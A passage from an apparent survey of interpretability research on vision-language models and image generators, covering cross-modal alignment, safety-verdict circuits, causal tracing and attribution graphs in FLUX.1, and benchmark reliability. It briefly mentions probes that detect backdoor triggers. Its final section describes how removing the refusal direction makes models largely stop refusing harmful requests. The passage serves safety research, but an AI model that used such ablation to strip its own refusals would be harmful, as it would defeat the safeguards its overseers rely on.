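The same-layer score rises from 0.10 to 0.45 mostly because the text representation changes. The image token at layer 2 already has a similarity of 0.40 to layer-12 text, so the rise does not show that the image token aligned late.

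The Mid-Layer Leap fits this pattern. Krojer and colleagues trained pairings of image encoders and language models. In the one that connected SigLIP to OLMo-7B, the leap disappeared once the image tokens reached the middle layers. Their nearest text neighbours then came from the same layer. In another pairing, with Qwen2-7B, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 throughout.

The gains from back-patching still suggest that later layers add something useful in the three models Nikankin and colleagues tested, all of which had been trained on images. If image tokens arrived in their final form, replacing early ones with later ones would achieve very little. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which both teams studied, image tokens change considerably from layer to layer, unlike in the frozen models behind most of the LatentLens results. That model's gains may therefore come from further processing of the picture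 as well as from a better match with text.

A third kind of evidence comes from Gemma-3-4B, where single transcoder features begin to represent both pictures and words at about layer 20. The underlying vectors could have become similar well before that. A transcoder processes one layer at a time, so it cannot detect a match between an image token at an early layer and text at a later one. It may also learn separate features for the picture and the word even when their directions overlap, as autoencoders do in contrastive models.

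### What carries over from text

Pictures and text are most likely to share circuits at the end of the computation. In LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues found seven attention heads that mattered at the answer position on all three of their tasks, whether the picture or the words were changed. Another twelve mattered only for pictures, and two only for text. The shared heads mainly reduced excess attention to a few uninformative image patches, so they did not appear to be finding the object themselves.

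Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues provide stronger evidence from their study of safety judgements. Besides editing pictures, they changed one word of a request, for example turning "Can I stand behind the railing?" into "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Copying the last token's activation from the safe prompt into the unsafe one had almost no effect in early layers, but from a certain layer on it restored the safe verdict almost completely. That layer was nearly the same for changed words and changed pictures: 45 and 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 19 and 18 in InternVL3-8B, and 26 for both in Gemma-3-12B.

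At that point, the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts had almost the same direction whether a word or the picture had been changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. A direction computed from edited pictures also changed the verdict when only a word differed, and vice versa. Of the 20 attention heads that mattered most for carrying the verdict to the last token, 12–16 were the same for words and pictures, compared with about 1–4 expected by chance.

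This is more overlap than Nikankin and colleagues found, but the comparison was easier. Every prompt in the safety experiment contained a picture, even when the only difference was a word, while the text versions of the five tasks contained no pictures. The safety results therefore show that the model can combine evidence from words and pictures in one final stage, but not that a circuit found without pictures will still be the right one when there is a picture.

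The direction also depends on the task. When the models answered a plain question about the same pictures, such as whether the traffic light was red, the answer reached the last token at about the same depth but along a different direction. The route from the picture to the last token can vary too. In the safety task, blocking the last token from attending to the picture had little effect, because the information had already reached the text tokens in between. In earlier work on naming objects, the last token took information directly from the image tokens.

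A researcher with a good explanation of a text task can therefore begin an image study with the same layers, heads and directions at the answer position, and patch them on image prompts to check that they still matter. At the question, the text components are likely to be sufficient, but a complete account has to include the others that the model uses with pictures. The researcher has to work out the part of the explanation that covers the data again. The best-known result from text is that MLP blocks recall a fact at the last token of its subject. Because the subject is part of the data, that step is among the least likely to carry over to a photograph.

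## Which language-model findings hold in image generators?

The best-known finding about language models, that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts, has no clear counterpart in image generators. Researchers have looked for the layers that produce concepts such as Van Gogh's style, and the layers they find depend on the generator, the concept and the test. Language-model interpretability methods have carried over better. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders yield readable features, and attribution graphs predict the effect of removing a feature about as well as they do in a language model. But each graph covers only one feature at one denoising step and leaves out most of the network.

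### One network, many steps

A text-to-image system chains several networks together. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, a denoising network uses them at every step, and a decoder usually turns the result into pixels. *DreamReader* (2026) notes that studies often examine one of these networks in isolation and use methods tied to a particular architecture, which makes it hard to reuse the latest tools from language models.

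Only the partly formed picture passes from one step to the next. The prompt's vectors are reset at each step, so anything the network computes about the prompt at step 1 can affect step 2 only through the picture. The network also receives the step number, which in diffusion transformers sets a scale and a shift for the activations in every block. The same concept can therefore produce different activations at early and late steps.

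Many generators also run the denoising network twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

noise = n(prompt) + α[n(prompt) − n(no prompt)]

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. If an edit changes only the prediction made with the prompt, guidance multiplies the change by 1 + α.

How text enters the model also matters. Cross-attention, used in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, gives every layer the same prompt vectors, and a researcher can give one layer a different prompt by swapping its text input. Joint attention, used in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, lets word tokens and image tokens attend to one another, so the word tokens change from layer to layer and come to depend on the image.

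### Causal tracing of Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. As in the GPT-2 XL experiments, they corrupted the subject's word vectors (those for "Van Gogh", for example) and restored clean activations one layer at a time. They repeated each restoration at every denoising step and used CLIP to score how well the final image matched the prompt.

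In the U-Net, restoring any of several layers helped, and which ones helped depended on what the team was tracing. The first self-attention layer, where positions in the picture attend to one another, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, which surprised the team because the prompt enters through them. They had little effect possibly because restoring one leaves the others supplying the corrupted prompt.

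The effect was much more localized in the text encoder. Restoring only the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token was enough to make the picture follow the prompt again. Meng and colleagues had also found that the subject's last token mattered in GPT-2 XL, but in the middle-layer MLP blocks. This position matters in both networks because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the last token of "Van Gogh" is the first with access to the whole name.

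This result holds for only some generators. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the same single place in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, whose text encoder comes from the language model T5. They concluded that it appears only when a generator relies on one CLIP text encoder. Tracing the U-Nets also gave inconsistent results. About 5% of SD-XL's layers had a causal effect, and no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong one.

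Their alternative, LocoGen, runs the test in the opposite direction. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, while the rest receive the full prompt. If the picture loses the artist's style, those few layers control it. LocoGen slides this window of layers along the network to find the smallest one that removes the style. The table gives the first layer of each window, which was two to five layers wide.

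| Generator | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |

OpenJourney resembles Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was trained further on pictures from Midjourney. The two models had the same locations, so the architecture seems to matter more than the details of training. DeepFloyd was again the exception. Its location for the British monarch started at layer 6 and the one for the US president at layer 12, so even two facts of the same kind had different locations.

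The results from tracing and from LocoGen are less contradictory than they look. Tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to bring the style back. LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers lose access to the artist's name. Neither shows where the generator stores Van Gogh's brushwork, because the weights that turn the name into brushstrokes may be in later layers. (Whether these locations are good places to edit comes up in the section on correcting facts.)

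### Locating concepts in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers are closer in design to language models, so one might expect their knowledge to be arranged in a more familiar way. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, tested three of them: PixArt-α and SANA, which use cross-attention, and FLUX, which uses joint attention. For each block, they measured how much a word adds to an image token:

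contribution = ‖Σ a·v·W‖

The sum is over attention heads, where a is the attention weight from the image token to the word, v is the information the word supplies through that head, and W is the head's output matrix. They averaged the sum over image tokens, prompts and seeds (a seed fixes the random noise a picture starts from), then ranked the blocks.

A large contribution is only correlational evidence, so they also intervened by replacing a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with "a character walking through a desert" in the top-ranked blocks. This is simple with cross-attention, but in FLUX they had to run both prompts and copy the word tokens from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the original run.

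In SANA, the important blocks formed a narrow group, while in PixArt-α they were more spread out. In FLUX, changing the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than it removed animals. Changing four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but removing Picasso's style typically required changing six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12.

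So the move to transformers did not bring back a rule like the one about middle layers in GPT-2 XL. According to *FairFlow* (2026), recent studies of diffusion transformers share the weaker finding that some layers matter far more than others.

### Autoencoders for a changing picture

A sparse autoencoder for an image generator has to cope with activations that change as the noise disappears. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, gave theirs the step number t and used it to adjust each activation x before encoding:

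x′ = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Suppose an entry of x is typically 2.0 at an early step and 1.0 at a late one. A scale of −0.5 at the early step and 0 at the late one makes both values 1.0, so the same dictionary can work for both steps.

The adjustment improved reconstruction slightly. Across PixArt-α's 28 layers, it lowered the average squared error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. Training an ordinary autoencoder on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962.

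The features included near and far regions, shadows, and an eagle's beak. Huang and colleagues saw the activations change abruptly at the step where outlines appeared, which supports the common view that image generators produce coarse structure before fine detail. They removed Rococo decoration from a building and made a boy look older by editing features. They acknowledge that such edits still work poorly on complex scenes and perform worse than specialised editing methods.

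Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, avoided the changing steps by training 150 autoencoders on two generators that make a picture in a single step. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its activations but used only 1.5% of its features, so an autoencoder can score almost perfectly on the usual measure of quality while leaving most of its features unused.

They used SigLIP 2, a contrastive model, to embed the image patches that activated each feature most. To make a dress red, for example, they subtracted the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" and chose the feature whose patches best matched the difference. They then added that feature's direction to the image tokens covering the dress. Over 1,000 edits, a single feature from the best dictionary achieved 86% of the gain from an ordinary steering direction in one generator and 78% in the other. However,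 computing the ordinary direction required generating the desired picture first.

The autoencoders also worked on SANA, from which one of the single-step generators was derived, although they had not been trained on SANA's activations. There, too, the best single feature achieved 86% of the ordinary direction's gain. At least for edits of this kind, a dictionary may work without information about the denoising step. These percentages are probably somewhat high, because SigLIP 2 was used both to select the features and to score the results, and the team reported the best result from several edit strengths for each picture. Edits that controlled the dress better did not reliably leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

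### Tracing circuits in FLUX.1

In early 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting task circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended attribution graphs to image generators. Its main model, FLUX.1 schnell, generates an image in four steps. In the model's first 19 blocks, image and word tokens have separate weights and interact only through joint attention. The next 38 blocks process both with shared weights.

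The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and adjusts its input for the step number, as TIDE does.

They retrained four transcoders without the adjustment. In the image stream, this made almost no difference. In the text stream, it roughly doubled the error at one layer, and at another the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error. The image-stream result fits TIDE's modest gain, because TIDE's autoencoders worked on image tokens.

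To build a graph, the researchers choose a target, which is one feature at one position, block and denoising step. It might be a feature for cat eyes, at a patch where the cat's face is forming. They run the prompt once and build the same kind of substitute as for a language model, with frozen attention and rescaling, and with transcoders and their errors in place of the MLP blocks. As long as the same features stay active, the target's value before ReLU is an exact sum:

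target = constant + Σ features + Σ errors + Σ inputs

The inputs are the prompt's vectors and the noisy image. Because joint attention connects the text and image streams, the graph can show a word feature contributing to an image feature.

The same calculation then runs for the most influential sources, and for their sources, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 chip. For a target in the image stream, the raw graph typically has about 10,000 nodes. Merging a feature's appearances at different positions and dropping the weakest nodes leaves about 310.

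The sum is exact only for the frozen substitute, so Mazur and colleagues removed features from the real FLUX.1 and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs with image-stream targets and 0.55 for those with text-stream targets. A similar test that other researchers ran on a language model gave 0.72. These results are the best evidence that attribution graphs work about as well in image generators as in language models, although the tests were not identical and the targets came from the team's own case studies.

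Image features also become more abstract with depth. At layer 6, they responded to edges and patches of colour, and by layer 12 they responded to bicycles, cat eyes, shadows and reflections. Features in the text stream tracked phrases such as "teddy bear" early on, but by layer 18 most of those the team examined responded to the marker that ends the prompt. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the image stream has taken over most of the prompt's content by then.

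### From prompt to picture

FLUX.1's circuits change from one denoising step to the next. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream features at each step and measured how much of the attribution came from the text stream. They repeated this at matching noise levels on FLUX.1 dev, which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40.

| Noise remaining | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
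|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

A high text share at the start is unsurprising, because the picture is still pure noise. By the fourth step, the partly formed picture already shows a cat, and the graph counts that information as coming from the image stream. The 5.4% text share at the end therefore does not measure the prompt's total contribution to the finished picture.

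An intervention confirms the change. For 12 prompts about cats, with three seeds each, the researchers multiplied the activations of the text stream's cat features by −30. Doing this in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 pictures, while doing it in the last two steps removed it from none. Multiplying by −30 is far stronger than switching a feature off, so the early result shows that changing these features can remove a cat, but not how much the model normally depends on them. The strength makes the late result more convincing, because even a change this large removed no cats.

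### Repairing a colour prior

FLUX.1 tends to give familiar objects their usual colour. When asked for a white stop sign, it often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature in the image stream that is active on red regions of any object. Text features for typically red things, which were active on the words "stop sign", raised this feature's value, while features for "white" lowered it, but often by too little to prevent a red sign.

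The repair based on the graph was to suppress the red feature together with three of the text features that drive it. On prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, this gave the requested colour for 26 to 30 of 30 seeds. Changing the red feature alone worked for a minority of seeds.

Changing four features might have a larger effect than changing one, regardless of which four are changed. To control for this, the researchers used every method to change the red feature and three others, multiplying all four activations by −80. The methods differed only in how they selected the other three features. Each row of the table covers 240 pictures, from eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one person labelled them without knowing which method had been used.

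| Features changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

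Using the graph produced the requested colour in 13 more pictures than using co-activation did, a difference of 5.4 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Co-activation is a correlational method that needs only a record of which features are active together on 48 prompts. Most of the improvement was therefore achievable without tracing a circuit.

Suppressing the graph's companions destroyed the object in 33 pictures, compared with 52 for co-activation. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the difference shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant when a vision-language model relabelled the pictures. Of the 33 cases, 30 came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", which lost its object on every seed. The other seven prompts accounted for only three. Redness may be part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so that suppressing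 everything associated with red also removes the strawberry.

The graph had a clearer advantage on the other two generators. These tests counted only the pictures that had been red before the change, and the vision-language model was the only judge. In FLUX.1 dev, the graph's companions gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they gave the requested colour in 65.7% and destroyed the object in 33.3%, compared with 41.4% and 57.6%. That failure rate leaves the repair in Stable Diffusion 3.5 without much practical use. The comparison left out ordinary steering vectors, so it does not show whether the repair needs a learned dictionary.

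### Features that hold a concept back

Graphs can also reveal features that keep a concept out of the picture. In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. They suspected it prevents cats from appearing when the prompt is for a dog. Reversing it alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 2.8% of pictures. Doing both at lower strengths turned the dog into a cat in 36.1%. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the text feature's effect because the strengths also changed.

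Another experiment separated the shape of a baseball bat from its identity. Suppressing features active on the words "baseball bat" often replaced the bat with a different object, such as a ball. Suppressing related features, active on words such as "batter" and "glove", left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of pictures. The figure was 37.5% when the vision-language model classified the pictures, because it still labelled many of the sticks as bats. The related features came from the graph and would not have appeared in a list of features active on "baseball bat".

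The range of useful strengths can be narrow. On prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", strengthening the "right" features tenfold and reversing the "left" features by the same factor moved the red object to the right in 85% of pictures. A factor of 30 degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition.

### Prompts that the picture ignores

Some failures occur even though the text stream seems to represent the prompt correctly. For "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness was active on the word "without", yet FLUX.1 usually drew a cat. Strengthening the emptiness features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the text stream's cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures. FLUX.1 apparently represents the negation, but the word "cat" still causes it to draw one. Similarly, some vision-language models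 gave the wrong colour although their image tokens contained the right one.

FLUX.1 seems to represent larger and smaller numbers in the right order without representing five precisely. When the prompt asked for five apples, text features for two, three, four, six, seven and eight were active as well as those for five. On prompts for five objects, the model drew an average of 5.31 objects without any change. Strengthening the "three" features lowered the average to 4.33, and strengthening the "seven" features raised it to 8.05. Strengthening the "five" features also raised it, to 6.44, which is further from five than the unchanged average.

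### What the graphs leave out

On average, features account for 84% of a target's value in the text stream but only 46% in the image stream. In the image stream, another 30% comes from errors, which include what the transcoders failed to reproduce and sources the search did not follow further. The inputs supply 12%, and the rest is lost when the method drops weak connections. The graphs are therefore least complete for the features closest to the finished picture.

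They also cover only 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. The other 41, which still run normally during every intervention, include all 38 in which words and image patches share weights. Modelling those 38 would have required 38 more transcoders, which the team didn't have the computing budget for. A feature may influence the picture in ways that depend on these later blocks and that the graph would not show.

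Within the blocks they cover, the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. A graph can show that information about "stop sign" reached a patch, but not why that patch attended to those words. The graphs also treat as fixed the scales and shifts that FLUX.1 computes from the step number and a summary of the prompt, so they omit any influence the prompt has through those values.

The replication on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was only partial. Its text share fell much less, and the graphs predicted the effects of removing features less well, with a median rank correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.69 for image-stream targets in FLUX.1 schnell. Even with about 25% of the noise remaining, 17.2% of the attribution came from the prompt's vectors without passing through any text feature, compared with about 1% in the two FLUX models. The transcoders supply no intermediate steps for this substantial route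 from prompt to picture. The case studies on cats and dogs, bats, counting and negation so far cover only FLUX.1 schnell, and they came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs.

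## How large is the gap today, and how is it measured?

In February 2025, Lin and colleagues concluded that researchers could extend the main language-model methods to images without complex changes, but they listed much work that was still missing. Researchers have since filled many of these gaps, at least in part. It is harder to say whether they now understand image models nearly as well as language models, because the two fields share no test and some of the standard tests for language models have proved unreliable.

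### What researchers have added since 2025

| Said to be missing | Since supplied | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for specific tasks | Circuits for object classes in image encoders, for five tasks in vision-language models, and for single features in image generators | Explanations of attention patterns, which current attribution graphs hold fixed |
| Studies of diffusion transformers | Rankings of blocks by their effect on a concept, feature dictionaries, attribution graphs | Graphs that cover the whole network; a rule for where concepts are located |
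| Studies of unified models | Pictures of what a text token represents; steering across image and text generation | Apparently, any circuit traced feature by feature |
| Steering without fine-tuning | Steering of vision-language models and image generators with directions and features | Routine comparison with ordinary steering vectors; reliable suppression of a concept |
| Sequential and large-batch editing | Not assessed | Not assessed |
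| Shared benchmarks and tools | Tests for autoencoders on image encoders; a toolkit for vision-language models | A common benchmark for features or circuits |

Most entries in the middle column come from work described in earlier sections, including the circuit studies by Nikankin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. (Editing has a section of its own, on correcting facts.)

### Unified models

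In a unified model, the image generator can read the vectors that the model computes while processing text. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, used this connection to turn text activations into pictures. When they asked "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", four unified models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. Their method, the V-LENS, takes the vector h of the word "animal" at some layer and adjusts it:

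v = μ_R + s · D(h − μ) / ‖D(h − μ)‖

Here μ is the average vector at the layer h comes from, and μ_R is the average at layer R, where v will be inserted. D rescales each entry to its usual spread at R, and s is the typical distance of vectors from μ_R. When the researchers prompt the model with "a photo of a thing" and replace the vector for "thing" with v at layer R, the model draws an elephant.

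They wrote sixteen questions of this kind and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly without naming the connecting object. Reading the last word of the description recovered the object for at least two-thirds of the questions in all five models. The logit lens and two similar methods ranked the object among their ten most likely words for at most four questions per model.

Other tests gave lower success rates. On a separate set of questions, the V-LENS recovered the object 33% of the time on average across three models, compared with 3% for pictures drawn from the word without its context. A stricter test used 30 pairs of descriptions that ended in the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and a tree. The models drew the right object for both descriptions in only 2 to 8 of the pairs. So context clearly affects the pictures, but the method misses many objects.

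A model may also have the right information even when the V-LENS draws the wrong picture. Three models often correctly answered questions about what a pronoun referred to while the V-LENS drew the wrong object. Braun and colleagues trained small add-ons to make the text activations produce the right picture, which raised the success rate from 2–11% to 86–94%. In a related test with short stories, training on pictures also improved two models' text answers. Copying an activation from a trained model into the original carried over part of the correction, which is evidence that these activations influence the answers.

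Few autoencoder studies have tested whether a direction can have the same effect in both image and text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports steering vectors that work across both kinds of output in unified models, along with cases where such methods fail.

### Video, speech and robot models

There is less work on other kinds of model. Earlier in 2026, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to video representations. *EraseSAE* (2026) reports no known earlier use of autoencoders in text-to-video generators. Ordinary autoencoders flatten an activation into a single vector, which discards information about where and when things happen in the video, so *EraseSAE* uses an autoencoder built from image filters that preserve this layout.

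In speech, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports very small circuits for specific tasks, similar to those in text models. Comparisons with randomly initialised models suggest that the circuits reflect what the encoders learned in training. According to the paper, no one had previously demonstrated circuit discovery at scale in modern speech encoders.

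Models that control robots take in images, instructions and readings of the robot's own position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five such models in which averaging activations over token positions destroyed information needed for the robot's actions, even though the autoencoder's reconstruction quality remained high. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has kept the information the model needs. Researchers have also extended causal tracing to video models, according to the same paper.

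### Benchmarks for images

Language-model researchers have two widely used benchmarks, MIB for circuits and causal variables and SAEBench for sparse autoencoders. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes MIB's two tracks. In one, each method produces circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a team cannot report only the size that suits its method. The other tests how well a method finds a given variable within the activations. Teams using these common tasks found, for example, that combining several circuit-finding methods worked well.

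Neither benchmark seems to have a multimodal equivalent, so many of the numbers in this field can't be compared. For example, Żukowska and colleagues measured circuit size in edges, while Nikankin and colleagues counted components, and the two teams defined faithfulness differently.

Some parts of a benchmark exist. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) proposes tasks and metrics for autoencoders in image encoders, LLaVA and diffusion models. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) introduces VLM-Lens, a toolkit for interpreting vision-language models.

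Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, came closest to a shared test. They match an autoencoder's features to attributes that people have labelled in photographs, allowing several features to stand for one attribute. They then use artificial pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. If z is 1 for each active feature and 0 for each inactive one, the response to the added stripes is

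δ = max z(after) − max z(before)

where each maximum covers the features matched to "striped". A good autoencoder gives +1 here and −1 for the features matched to "solid".

In checks by Klotz and colleagues, only these two measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edited images, so a feature that correlates with stripes may respond to something else. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their tests cover the image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, but not vision-language models, image generators or circuits.

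### How solid is the language-model baseline?

The comparison assumes that researchers have reliable ways to measure progress on text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with SAEBench. One of its metrics trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then deletes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others survive. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With 50 features deleted, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.021. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable at the 95% level, it has to exceed roughly

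2.78 × √2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.08

On one metric, two autoencoders would have to differ by almost as much as the average score to be told apart. With 500 features deleted, the score fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin advises against using this metric and one other. The most reliable alternative used 113 datasets but still did not reliably separate similar autoencoders. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use artificial activations whose true features are known, and found that one kind of autoencoder improved its reconstructions without learning those features.

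Random baselines raise a related doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had randomly set, frozen parts. When five features were used to classify text, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported the similar result, mentioned earlier, for language models with random weights.

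Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and distinguished four claims that need separate evidence: that an autoencoder recovers the right structure, that its features have a clear meaning, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. In one comparison, classifiers built on autoencoder features seemed to outperform ordinary classifiers, but the advantage shrank when researchers gave the ordinary classifiers a better way to combine information from different tokens.

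Steering is less settled. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. On the same benchmark, its autoencoder features steered almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. However, Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they are supposed to find concepts without labels.

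Newer tools can still do better in more controlled tests. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block could be active at once, which gave them known units to look for. A transcoder recovered the directions these neurons write to with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. This supports using transcoders for circuit tracing, though their recovery was imperfect even in a model designed to make it easy.

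### Comparing like with like

The number of papers is a poor measure of understanding. Barez and colleagues describe three teams that studied how small networks learned a type of algebra. The first team proposed an explanation, the second found it incomplete and proposed another, and the third found both incomplete. This work eventually produced a better explanation, but after the first paper, researchers understood less than they seemed to.

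Comparisons that use roughly the same test for text and images are more informative, and the few that exist suggest a moderate gap. Mazur and colleagues predicted the effects of removing image features from FLUX.1 almost as well as others had predicted the effects of removing features from a language model. In a study by Nikankin and colleagues, image circuits needed about twice the share of the model's components that text circuits did to reach the same faithfulness threshold. In *Line of Sight* (2025), autoencoders preserved a vision-language model's behaviour about as well as autoencoders in text-only models preserve theirs. Replacing all the image tokens with the autoencoders' reconstructions lowered the model's accuracy on questions about images only slightly.

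These tests measure how well a method performs, though, not how much of a model anyone can explain. A researcher can reconstruct an activation almost perfectly and still not know what most of its features do.

### Small open models

Most of the detailed work on vision-language models uses open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. A few studies, such as the safety experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, use larger models but read or patch whole activations instead of tracing features through the network. The strongest commercial models are much larger, and outside researchers generally can't inspect or change their activations.

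Barez and colleagues consider it intractable for now to scale cross-layer transcoders from 9 billion parameters to frontier models. Many newer models also use mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, sometimes more than 256, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Patching an activation can change which experts the later layers choose, which makes it hard to tell whether the output changed because of the activation's content or because different experts processed it. This problem affects both text and images, so solving it for text would probably help with images too.

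### Should researchers extend the methods now?

Some researchers think it is too early to extend interpretability to new kinds of model. They argue that it has yet to prove clearly useful even on text, and that showing it can work at all matters more. They see little reason to expect that a method that solved the problem for text would fail on images. They accept that some work on images is sensible, both as a hedge and to check for unexpected obstacles. Barez and colleagues, whose survey mainly concerns text, support part of this view. They describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested, and warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay other safeguards.

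Useful results on text don't necessarily require the more elaborate tools. For example, Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes could detect almost perfectly when a trigger had activated a language model's hidden harmful behaviour.

Supporters of extending interpretability methods beyond language models point out that leading models already take images as input. They also think the methods may be easier to develop on images. An image generator can be far smaller than a comparably impressive language model. For a network that compresses and restores pictures, the ideal output is known exactly, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word. Text also provides ready-made names for concepts, so researchers may look only for concepts that have names. Many visual patterns have no name, so studying them could lead to methods that also find unfamiliar concepts in language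 models.

Checks that sceptics would accept have already shown that methods that work on text may not work well on images. Tracing with random noise gave a misleading picture of BLIP, and a fast circuit-finding method from language models worked poorly on vision transformers. There is less evidence that work on images will improve the understanding of text, but the V-LENS is promising because its pictures revealed concepts in text tokens that the word-based lenses usually missed.

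## Do safety directions found in text work on images?

Strengthening the direction that controls refusal in a language model also makes vision-language models refuse more harmful pictures, but this works well only after researchers correct for the effect of adding any picture, regardless of its content. Adding a picture makes some models refuse more and others less, so a defence that works on one model can fail on another. Researchers know much less about how models recognise harm in pictures.

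### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the direction with the usual recipe for a steering vector:

r = mean(h, harmful requests) − mean(h, harmless requests)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer, near the end of the prompt. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the inner product h·r̂ (the projection) measures how much of r̂ an activation contains. Replacing h with

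h − (h·r̂)r̂

at every layer and token removed the direction, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. It found that the directions differed, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

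A vision-language model usually gets its refusal behaviour from the language model it was built on. Developers have trained that language model to refuse harmful text, but they add little safety training with images because harmful images are harder to collect. Image tokens pass through the same layers as text, so the refusal direction is still there. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested whether images activate it in a useful way.

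### Why simple steering refused safe pictures

They computed r̂ from text alone, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and keeping only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe pictures, while steering one layer at a time:

h′ = h + α(h·r̂)r̂

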